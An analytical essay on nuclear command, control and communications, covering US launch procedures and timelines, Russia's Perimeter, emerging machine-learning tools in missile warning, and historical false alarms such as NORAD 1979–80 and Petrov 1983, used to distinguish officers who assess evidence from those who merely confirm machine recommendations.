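# Human judgement and AI recommendations in nuclear command

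## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where computers enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order to its forces. The American system has more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, aircraft and telephone lines, which the armed services added piecemeal from the 1950s onward. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the system's governing requirement as "always/never", meaning that a president's order must always get through and no weapon may ever go off without one.

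Nine states have nuclear weapons, and several of their governments have promised that a human being will always decide whether to use them. Computers have been used in the work leading up to that decision since the late 1950s, when the United States connected its air-defence radars and command centres through one of the first computer networks. In machine learning, a newer development, software derives its rules from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions. Such software can sort sensor signals, combine them with intelligence reports and propose courses of action. A president could therefore keep the formal decision while software does more of the work of finding out what is happening. The value of the promise would then depend on whether the president weighs the evidence or only approves a conclusion the software has already produced.

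Most details of nuclear command are secret. The public record consists of a few released documents, primers that researchers write for legislators, procurement notices and speeches by officers. It contains far more about the United States than about any other country.

### From detection to launch

The American sequence begins when satellites detect the heat of a ballistic missile's exhaust. The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) can detect it during the first few minutes of flight, while the missile's engines are burning. SBIRS succeeded the Defense Support Program, a constellation from the 1970s. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired that program's last two satellites.

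When the engines stop, the bright heat source disappears and radar has to take over. Large ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain track the missile through the middle of its flight. Because the satellite's infrared sensor responds to heat and radar responds to reflected radio waves, sunlight that causes a false satellite detection should produce no matching radar echo. Warning officers call agreement between the two "dual phenomenology", and it is the main technical safeguard against acting on a false signal.

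The fullest public account of that safeguard comes from an instruction that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and released with redactions in 2018. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, cautions that STRATCOM may since have replaced it, though he thinks the basic design still holds. Under the instruction, officers rate warning coverage by how well infrared sensors and radars can both detect missiles launched from land or from submarines. It also sets a separate standard, "stereo coverage", under which two satellites view one missile from different angles. Stereo coverage improves the estimate of where the missile is going but does not satisfy the two-sensor rule, because both satellites measure heat and the same disturbance could mislead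 both.

The next step is attack assessment, which means judging whether an attack is real, how large it is and what it is aimed at. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, validates and characterises the event and warns both governments. STRATCOM's instruction divides warning into detection (picking out a launch from background such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out whether the launch threatens anyone the United States protects) and notification (passing the result to command centres). Officers can adjust each of these to catch more real events and accept more spurious reports, or the reverse, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

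The military makes that adjustment differently for different missiles. Against short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders want the fastest possible report and knowingly accept more false ones. For an attack on the United States, the instruction leaves "little room for error". Yet the military uses the same satellites and some of the same ground stations for both.

If a warning survives these checks, officers convene a series of telephone conferences, most of which involve only the military. In October 1979, for example, a radar in Oregon registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, which led to a threat assessment conference (National Security Archive, *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*). At the highest level, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defence (Congressional Research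 Service, *Defense Primer*, 2021). There the president hears the assessment and chooses among responses that planners prepared long before. A military aide carrying a summary of those options in a briefcase stays near the president at all times.

The US president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), the president may ask for advice but does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress, and the advisers must then transmit and carry out the order. The chain of command verifies that the order comes from the president but does not vote on whether it is wise.

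STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska can then send coded launch messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines, with airborne command posts as a backup. Crews authenticate the message and launch. Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that in every known arrangement, a leader or group of leaders decides and a chain of people passes the order down, and none has a button that directly ignites the engines.

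### How long the steps take

The US government publishes no timetable for this sequence, so the available figures come from physics, recollection and outside estimates. Several come from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading researcher on nuclear command. Another comes from Ronald Reagan, who complained in a memoir of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) gives a looser range for the same decision.

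| Step | Published time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | Within minutes of liftoff | Cortino and Murphy |
| Warning crew gives a first assessment | About 3 minutes | Blair's estimate |
| President considers and decides | 6 minutes; or tens of minutes at best, possibly far fewer | Reagan; TWZ |
| Order to launch, land-based missiles | About 5 minutes | Blair's estimate |
| Order to launch, submarine missiles | About 15 minutes | Blair's estimate |
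| Flight of a land-based missile between continents | Under 30 minutes | Cortino and Murphy, on the first Soviet missiles |
| Flight of a missile from a submarine near the coast | Roughly 10 to 15 minutes | Common outside estimate |

There is no agreed figure for how long radar takes to confirm a launch, because the time depends on where the missile comes from. Ground radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon, so it detects one launched from deep inside Russia or China several minutes after a satellite does.

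The pressure on a launch decision comes from the short flight time of the attacking missiles. Suppose they take thirty minutes to reach the American silos. If detection takes roughly two minutes, the first assessment three and launching the silo missiles five, about twenty minutes remain for radar confirmation, finding the president, setting up the conference, the briefing and the decision. A submarine-launched missile that arrives in fifteen minutes leaves about five minutes for these steps, and one that arrives in ten leaves almost none. Following the two-sensor rule, which exists to prevent a mistake, uses some of the limited time available.

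This matters most under launch on warning, the practice of launching a nuclear response after an attack is detected but before it lands. The argument for it is that missile silos are in known locations, so a president who waits may lose the missiles in them. Submarines at sea, by contrast, would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept the capability to launch during an attack but said the United States did not rely on it. Outsiders cannot tell how well that distinction would hold up in a real attack.

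Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that launch on warning may leave leaders minutes to decide, while other crises leave days or weeks. Lin thinks nuclear use is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start a war. In that case, leaders would rely on intelligence summaries and planning tools long before any satellite detected a launch.

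### Other nuclear-armed states and Russia's Perimeter

Russia's system most resembles the American one. It has warning satellites and radars, keeps many missiles ready to fire at short notice and allows for launch on warning. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a communications briefcase, but it is not publicly certain how many of them must take part in an order. China's leadership acts through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China pledges never to use nuclear weapons first and for decades kept most warheads apart from their missiles. However, the Pentagon now judges that China is building the satellites, radars and procedures for a launch-on-warning option.

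Britain and France are under less time pressure because neither has land-based missiles to lose and each keeps at least one armed submarine hidden at sea. The British prime minister decides whether to launch, and leaves handwritten instructions aboard the submarines in case an attack destroys the government. In France the president decides. India and Pakistan both assign the decision to councils under the prime minister, though the army has far more influence in Pakistan. India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but Pakistan has not. Because the two countries are neighbours, a missile could travel between them in a few minutes, which is too little time for anything like the American sequence.

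Russia also has Perimeter, which Soviet engineers brought into service in the mid-1980s to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. According to Blair and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground shocks, flashes and radiation, while the system tested whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, launch authority would pass to a small duty crew in a deep bunker, who could fire special rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Western writers often call Perimeter the "Dead Hand" and often describe it as a machine that would launch a nuclear war unaided, but in these better-informed accounts a human crew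 holds the launch authority.

On these accounts, Perimeter is semi-automatic, because people switch it on and take the last step. The designers considered a version without the crew, but by Yarynich's account the Soviet leadership rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Its present design is not public, including how much of it now runs without people. Even in the older version, the human presence offers limited reassurance, since the officers in the bunker would presumably have known little about events above ground beyond what the sensors reported.

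### Detecting, interpreting and recommending

"AI in nuclear command" covers detection, interpretation and recommendation, which have very little in common. Detection means establishing that something happened, such as a hot object rising from a particular place at a particular time. Interpretation means working out whether it was a test, a satellite launch, a regional strike or the start of an attack. Recommendation means proposing a response. Detection has long been automated, interpretation is partly automated, and automated recommendation is new, as far as outsiders can tell.

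At the detection stage, computers turn raw infrared data into missile tracks, and people review the tracks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing systems as semi-automated, with operators still interpreting the incoming data. Some of the automation handles routine data transfer. Under the 2011 instruction, for example, sensors send each report along both a fast path and a slower, more robust one, and software discards the duplicate so that one launch does not look like two. In September 2025, a warning squadron in Colorado began operating newer data-processing software. Space Operations Command advertised it as faster, more accurate and more automated, but did not call it AI in the announcement.

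One project uses machine learning to weed out false missile tracks. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an official Space Force article, reports that crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These false alarms are stray tracks on an operator's screen, and operators dismiss them long before anyone calls a conference. The new software examines dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, and classifies it as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut the false ones by 80% without discarding a real event.

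If the two operational figures describe the same stream of data, crews see five or six real events a month among roughly 6,500 false ones. An 80% cut would leave about 1,300 false tracks, or some 240 for each real event. This would demand much less of the crews' attention, and a tired operator with fewer distractions may well judge better. The perfect score on real events is harder to interpret, because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the trial. If the ratio of real to false tracks matched the operational one, the trial included only about 83 real tracks. Zero misses in 83 is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 3.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The engineers may have used many more real launches, and probably should have.

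The published descriptions also differ on what the operator sees. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that the software removes them from view. An executive at Northrop Grumman, the contractor, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would flag a track as probably not a missile and still show it to the operator, who would make the decision. Operators can overrule the software only if they can see the events it judges to be false. The project's leader said the aim was to cut what operators must read, evaluate and understand "so that all they have to do is make the final decision". The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025. There is no public record of whether crews now use it, and Agahi, writing in November 2026, could cite only its development in 2024.

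Part of interpreting a missile warning is geometry. Given a track, a computer can estimate where the missile will land and how soon. The rest depends on context, such as whether a country announced a test, whether a war is under way, and whether one missile makes sense as an opening attack. In the 2011 instruction, people still do most of this work, in conversation with each other. Crews report by voice as well as by data link, and staff at the warning centre use all available information to determine whether an event is real. The instruction also mentions "walkers", who Hayes thinks were staff moving between consoles to reconcile what different screens showed.

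A Pentagon plan of September 2026 would have software do much of that reconciling. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for tools to fuse satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into a single picture of space and missile threats. It wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The tools should attribute events to particular actors and issue alerts with confidence scores. They should also show their reasoning and where their data came from, which is sensible, but it is unclear how much of either an operator could take in at that speed.

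This was a request for proposals, with bids due on 24 September, so it shows what the Pentagon wants but not that any such system is in service. The notice does not mention nuclear command, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the work as a missile-defence project. It may not stay separate from nuclear command, because regional and strategic warning already share so much hardware. The notice also does not specify whether an officer would see infrared and radar reports separately or only the fused result, which matters for the two-sensor rule.

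Under the 2011 instruction, a warning crew already correlates an event and makes a recommendation to the NORAD commander. Officials now describe software that would help make recommendations. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex and urgent situations, and added that AI must never make the decisions. A month later he gave the example of a president asking how to carry out a course of action and STRATCOM returning with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. People disagree about whether faster answers give leaders more time to think or lead them to act sooner. STRATCOM has not published what the tools do, what data they use or whether they rank the options they produce.

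Further down the chain, the proposals concern how the order is delivered. Describing a future network, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command suggested in 2025 that AI should find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces, since no human operator could compare hundreds of possible paths, some of them compromised. Lin finds no serious proposal to entrust the launch decision itself to a computer.

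### In the loop, on the loop

Officials usually answer worries about the role of computers by saying there will be a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, so the action goes ahead if the person does nothing. The Defense Innovation Unit asked for alerts that could support human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or fully automated workflows, but did not define these terms.

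The phrase "human in the loop" also doesn't specify which human or which loop. At the 2025 panel that TWZ covered, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said the human would be the president, deciding whether to use the weapon. Neuman, on the same panel, wanted a human to make sure that the data in transit was "exactly right". These are different people doing different jobs. A president who approves a launch is in the loop even if no human checked the data and software did all the discarding, combining and scoring of evidence.

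Specialists disagree about how much of that software exists in nuclear command today. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop at which some thirty specialists and officials concluded that AI was already part of the system, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Three months after that summary appeared, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AI. The workshop participants counted older, rule-based programs that merge data for early warning as "classic AI", and thought the United States was probably still exploring machine learning. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, since Cotton had announced AI decision-support tools for STRATCOM the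 year before. The safest reading is that rule-based automation is well established in early warning, that machine learning is being developed close to early-warning systems and perhaps inside them, and that nobody outside government can say how far its use now extends. Lin writes that it is not publicly known how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command.

There is no public account of what the NORAD commander sees on screen during an assessment, or of whether any machine-generated score reaches the US president's conference. It is also not known whether the US government still lacks agreed guidance for judging proposed uses of AI in NC3, as the workshop found. For Russia and China, outsiders don't even have a redacted document comparable to the 2011 US instruction.

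## The difference between assessing evidence and confirming a recommendation

Assessing evidence means weighing it so that different evidence would have led to a different answer. Confirming a recommendation means approving it without using evidence that could have shown it to be wrong. The difference lies in how the officer would have answered if the machine had been wrong, so an observer may not be able to see it. In both cases, the officer looks at a screen, pauses and says yes.

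Let *m* be the machine's conclusion, *e* any other evidence the officer can get, and *a*(*m*, *e*) the officer's answer. An officer who merely confirms the recommendation gives the answer *m*, whatever *e* is. An officer who assesses the evidence changes the answer in the direction *e* supports. The extra evidence must also help distinguish an attack from a false alarm. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing *e* if there is an attack divided by the probability of seeing it if there isn't. If the ratio is close to 1, the evidence is useless for this purpose, however much of it there is.

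### What assessing requires

To assess a warning, an officer needs evidence other than the machine's conclusion, such as a separate radar feed or a phone line to someone who has one, and the skill to read it. The officer also needs enough time to examine that evidence before answering, and must be able to refuse without breaking the rules or ending a career. Finally, the answer has to depend on the evidence, because an officer who meets all the other conditions can still approve out of habit.

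Decision-support systems do very little to guarantee that operators assess the evidence rather than just confirm the recommendation. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) notes that designers of these systems give people the power to accept, revise or reject the output. The option to refuse is only formal, because an operator who overrides the system takes the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the system.

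Within the same task, a person may assess the evidence on one question and only confirm a recommendation on another. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports about Lavender, a program that Israel's military allegedly used to mark people in Gaza for bombing. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. On that account, he assessed the target's sex, since he would presumably have rejected a woman, but only confirmed the program's judgement that the man was a combatant.

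Between reading raw signals and answering yes or no there are several intermediate arrangements, which differ in what reaches the person.

| What reaches the person | What the person still has to judge | Machine errors the person could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor signals | Whether a signal is an object at all | Almost any, given skill and time |
| Separate tracks from different sensors | Whether the sensors agree | A faulty sensor, or a fault in the software that combines them |
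| One combined picture, with its sources available on request | Whether to look behind the picture | The same, but only if the person looks |
| A conclusion with a score and reasons | Whether the reasons are plausible | Conclusions that clash with what the person already knows |
| Several proposed responses | Which response fits the situation | Badly matched responses, but not a false premise shared by all of them |
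| One recommendation | Yes or no | Obvious absurdities |

Being closer to the raw data is not always better. A crew that had to read every infrared signal by eye would run out of time and attention, and most presidents couldn't interpret the signals at all. Separate tracks from different sensors may be the most useful level of detail, because people can compare them in seconds without understanding the processing behind them.

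### Delegation and trust in experts

Leaders can also delegate, which is neither assessing nor confirming. A leader who delegates decides in advance that somebody else, or a fixed rule, will settle a certain kind of case. The Soviet leadership did this with Perimeter, a system that, once turned on, gave a bunker crew conditional authority to launch. Delegation can be reckless, but everyone involved knows that the leader isn't judging the case. Confirming is less open, because the record shows that a person judged the case when nobody did.

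Trusting an expert is harder to distinguish from merely confirming a recommendation. A president can't read radar returns and has to take the NORAD commander's word for what they show. This is reasonable if the commander has looked at the evidence, has a record that others have tested, and can answer questions such as "do the radars show it too?" The president is then assessing the evidence indirectly, because a different report from the commander would have led to a different decision. An investigator could check for this by tracing who relied on whom. The evidence has been assessed if the chain ends with someone who compared sources, but not if it ends with someone who relied on a program's output, no matter how many people signed.

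Software that has classified thousands of launches correctly is arguably an expert that deserves some trust, just as pilots trust their altimeters. But its record covers only the dismissal of things that were not nuclear attacks, and nobody can test it on real ones. Human officers have the same gap in their record, so the gap doesn't show that they would do better. It is a good reason not to rely on either alone.

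### NORAD in November 1979 and June 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, test data simulating a mass Soviet attack entered the live warning system at NORAD's command post in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. It also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays the explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. According to Brown, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, and its staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real.

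SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data that did not pass through NORAD's computer. Within sixty seconds, officers there noticed that this data did not fit a mass attack. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no missiles. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the warning false in under six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, a short entry on an Air Force history site, gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that there was no attack.

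The officers were clearly assessing evidence. If more than 200 missiles had been in flight, working satellites and radars would almost certainly have detected some of them, so the likelihood ratio for the lack of detections was close to zero. The officers didn't need to know what had gone wrong, and nobody ever fully found out. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that after four months of tests his investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

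Lin thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 false alarm for a real attack, because a realistic test supplies all the sensor readings of one. According to Brown's memo, however, the test data corrupted NORAD's picture but not the direct feeds to SAC and the Pentagon. An AI that received only NORAD's processed output could not have detected the error, but one that also received the direct feeds might have noticed the mismatch sooner than the officers did. In this case, which data the judge received probably mattered more than whether the judge was human.

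A famous story about the same alarm involves someone with much less information. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the former defence secretary Robert Gates, who wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The details are doubtful, since Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* places the alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and three calls are hard to fit into Brown's six minutes. But if something like it happened, Brzezinski had only a number over the telephone and could not have assessed anything himself. It was to his credit that he waited for someone else to check the number.

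The alarms of June 1980 came instead from a faulty chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, records that the count quickly jumped to 200 and that 2,020 land-based missiles appeared a few minutes later. Twelve minutes into the episode, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles, and then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly all landed. When SAC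 telephoned NORAD, the officers there had no sign of an attack. Their screens received data by another route and never showed the false numbers.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report on an investigation for the Senate, found that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Officers gave three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. According to Brown, the sensor readings appeared on the same display boards as the computer's output, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start.

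The only direct evidence about missiles was that the sensors had detected none. The argument from sequence depended on what officers already believed an attack would look like, and it worked because the fault produced such an implausible one. It would not have helped in 1979, when the test data showed a plausible attack. The disagreement between command posts was also luck, because the chip happened to corrupt each post's messages at random. If the fault had sent every post the same believable number, officers would have had only the sensors to rely on.

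People's actions did not always follow their assessments. SAC's duty officer was under instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, so crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines while SAC's officers were still finding out whether the warning was real. At the Pentagon, the duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference set off further routine steps, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. In both cases, officers were following a prewritten rule, which is closer to delegation than to confirming a recommendation. SAC later changed its rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's messages before alerting the bombers.

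Hart and Goldwater wrote that the human part of the system had "correctly evaluated" the false information. But they also noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were false, and wondered whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of stray data. Brown told Carter in a memo that the incidents further weakened his confidence in the computers. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The officers read the sensors correctly at a time when they didn't expect a war, and nobody knows how much weight they would give a radar that showed no missiles if they did.

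### Stanislav Petrov in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. The bunker received data from Oko, a new Soviet satellite system that monitored the American missile fields. Its computers reported one launch, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.

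Petrov was right that the alarm was false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun had lined up at that moment. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out such light.

It is less clear how Petrov knew the alarm was false, or whether he did. American officials documented the NORAD alarms within days or weeks, but the public account of Petrov's alarm depends largely on interviews he gave years later, and they differ. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that a separate group of operators also watching the American missile forces told him they had registered nothing, but the protocol treated them as a support service and required the decision to rest on the computer readouts.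 In an Associated Press interview, carried in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), the supporting evidence was that ground radar could not confirm a launch.

The lack of radar detections was at first only weak evidence against an attack. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only when they rose above the horizon, which Forden and colleagues estimate would have left about fifteen minutes before impact, compared with roughly thirty with satellites. For about the first fifteen minutes, the radars would therefore have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming, so the likelihood ratio was about 1. Later, a continued lack of detections would have become strong evidence against an attack. By Petrov's own account, he felt sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. The other operators' report could have been stronger evidence if their equipment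 was independent of the faulty satellite, but this is unclear from the BBC interview.

Petrov's best-known reason was the small number of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said, in a remark Forden quotes. His superiors had repeatedly told him to expect a massive strike. He was applying a prior belief about American strategy to a number that came from the same faulty system. This reasoning would have failed against a limited strike, or against a large one whose first five missiles appeared before the rest. It also depended on the weather, because sunlight, as Forden points out, could have produced hundreds of apparent launches instead of a handful.

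Petrov also had reasons to doubt the machine itself. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017) notes that the system was fairly new and he did not completely trust it. He told the BBC that the strength of the alert made him suspicious. A target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he wasn't sure that was possible under the circumstances. His doubts were well informed because he had helped design and install the facility.

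Another of Petrov's explanations had nothing to do with evidence. Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War*, quotes him as putting the odds at 50-50 and adding that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. He told the Associated Press nearly the opposite in the same year, saying that he had no time to think about whether he would start a war and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. The difference matters for the definition because someone who refuses to start a war would presumably refuse to report even a real attack, which someone judging the computer's reliability might have reported.

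Petrov was probably assessing the evidence, though it was thin and he relied heavily on prior beliefs. His reasoning about the five missiles implies that he would have taken five hundred more seriously, so his answer did depend on what the screen showed. Using prior beliefs was not improper, since no one can interpret a warning without them. But his made him reliable only against false alarms that looked unlike the attack he expected.

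Petrov's 50-50 estimate also shows that assessing the evidence didn't settle what to report. If he really thought a false alarm was no likelier than an attack, the consequences of each possible mistake must have decided what he reported, whether or not he had time to think about them in those terms. He reported a malfunction and apparently didn't mention his uncertainty. A superior who heard only "false alarm" would have been in much the same position as someone who receives a machine's conclusion without its error rate.

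Writers often overstate how much depended on Petrov. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits his doubts alone with stopping a retaliatory launch. But Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and nuclear forces specialist, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov recalled its officers calling him for more information. He was therefore one check among several, and a mistake by him might not have started a war.

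Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who talk about a human in the loop presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. If so, they are imagining an unusual person. Petrov knew the system from the inside and went against a protocol that gave the computer priority. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues, whom the army had taught to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm.

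### The Norwegian rocket and the KGB's computer model

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar detected it correctly, but it was hard to interpret because it climbed to nearly 930 miles and looked to the radar crew like an American submarine-launched missile that might explode high in the atmosphere to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

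Forden infers that Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was under way, because Russia's satellites still covered the American missile fields around the clock. Such a display would have been good evidence against a large attack from silos, but it could not have shown whether this rocket was hostile, since a missile launched from a submarine would not have come from those fields. The most useful evidence was the notice that the launch's organisers had sent Russia beforehand, but it evidently did not settle the matter for the people watching the radar. There is no public record of what Yeltsin looked at, what advisers told him or what would have changed his mind. We therefore can't tell from this case whether he assessed the evidence or accepted someone else's conclusion, although many accounts treat it as a triumph of human judgement.

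NORAD had faced a similar problem on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, explains that one missile seemed to be on a path that could reach the United States. The missiles were real, so agreement between satellites and radar would have confirmed only that they existed. To rule out an attack, officers needed to watch where the missiles went or know about the exercise.

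In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders faced the much broader question of whether the United States was preparing to strike first. From 1981, the KGB's "main objective" was "not to miss" an enemy's preparations for nuclear war, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov (National Security Archive, 2018). The KGB also used a computer model to compare the power of the two countries. Public descriptions of the model come mainly from a once-secret American review of the 1983 war scare, released in 2015. According to these descriptions, it combined tens of thousands of weighted military, economic and political factors into a single score, with the United States fixed at 100. KGB analysts reportedly considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above, and by 1984 its score had fallen to about 45.

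If this is accurate, the model was very different from the alarms at NORAD. It measured relative power, and its users had to assume that a stronger America would attack. They could not check that assumption against radar. An officer who doubts a missile warning finds out within half an hour whether it was real, but a leader who doubts a forecast of hostile intent may wait years and learn nothing, because the absence of an attack is equally consistent with successful deterrence. KGB officers under orders not to miss signs of war also had strong reason to report doubtful ones, and a program that added up their reports would have produced a precise score that reflected their fears.

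It is not known whether the model changed anyone's mind. The American review concluded that Soviet leaders believed the United States was seeking a decisive advantage, possibly to strike first. They had other reasons for alarm, including new American missiles in Europe. The model's score may have driven their fear or merely made it look scientific. A Politburo member could have assessed the score only by asking which factors had lowered it and whether analysts outside the KGB agreed. There is no public evidence about whether any of them did.

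### Three hypothetical officials

Real cases rarely reveal what someone would have done if the evidence had been different. Imaginary ones can simply stipulate it.

An officer who rejects every alarm isn't assessing evidence, because the answer would be the same whatever the evidence was. Such an officer can still have an excellent record. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979, and another 69 in the first half of 1980, that officers called to evaluate a possible threat to North America. None of those threats turned out to be an attack, so an officer who answered "false" each time without looking at the screen would have been right all 147 times. That record would look better than that of a conscientious colleague who sometimes hesitated. Good outcomes, Petrov's included, therefore can't by themselves show that anyone weighed the evidence. An officer who rejects every alarm would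 also dismiss a real attack. Brown worried about a milder version of this in June 1980, when he told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause officers to ignore a real one.

Some readers may want exactly this kind of officer. If false alarms are common, surprise attacks extremely rare and a mistaken launch catastrophic, never launching on a warning may well be the best policy, especially for a country whose submarines could retaliate later. That is a serious argument against launch on warning, but a government that has considered the consequences should settle it openly. A state that plans to launch on warning while secretly depending on its officers to refuse has no reliable policy, because it can't be sure whether the next officer will refuse.

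If a machine makes one mistake in every thousand cases and there are 78 cases a year, as at NORAD in 1979, it will make a mistake about once every thirteen years. For most of a career, an officer who studies every warning and one who approves without reading would have identical logs, so their rates of agreement with the machine don't reveal which officer studies the warnings. Supervisors can tell them apart only when the machine is wrong, and if they don't want to wait for a mistake, they would have to create a test case with a wrong recommendation.

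An officer who approves a recommendation without reading the evidence may be acting rationally. If a tool is right 999 times out of 1,000, a busy officer might do worse by interfering, and experiments show that people follow good advice too little and bad advice too much. Approving without reading may be sensible for sorting routine tracks, but it adds no protection against the rare wrong recommendation, which the officer is there to catch. Amoroso and colleagues argue that in nuclear warning, high average accuracy doesn't rule out a rare false detection, so someone has to check each alarm, and the time this takes may cancel out the time the software saved. A government can choose speed, checking, or perhaps some of each, but it should not count the officer's approval as a check if the schedule leaves no time for one.

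Suppose three analysts separately brief a president, and each recommends treating a warning as real. The president listens carefully, asks sensible questions and would have hesitated if any of them had disagreed. Unknown to the president, all three formed their views by reading the output of the same AI model. The president appears to be assessing the evidence, because different advice would have changed the decision. But an error in the model would probably have misled all three analysts, so they were unlikely to reveal it by disagreeing. The president has in effect heard one opinion three times, and would be more confident than after a single briefing without much justification. How much more confident the president should be has to be calculated from how far the analysts' errors are linked.

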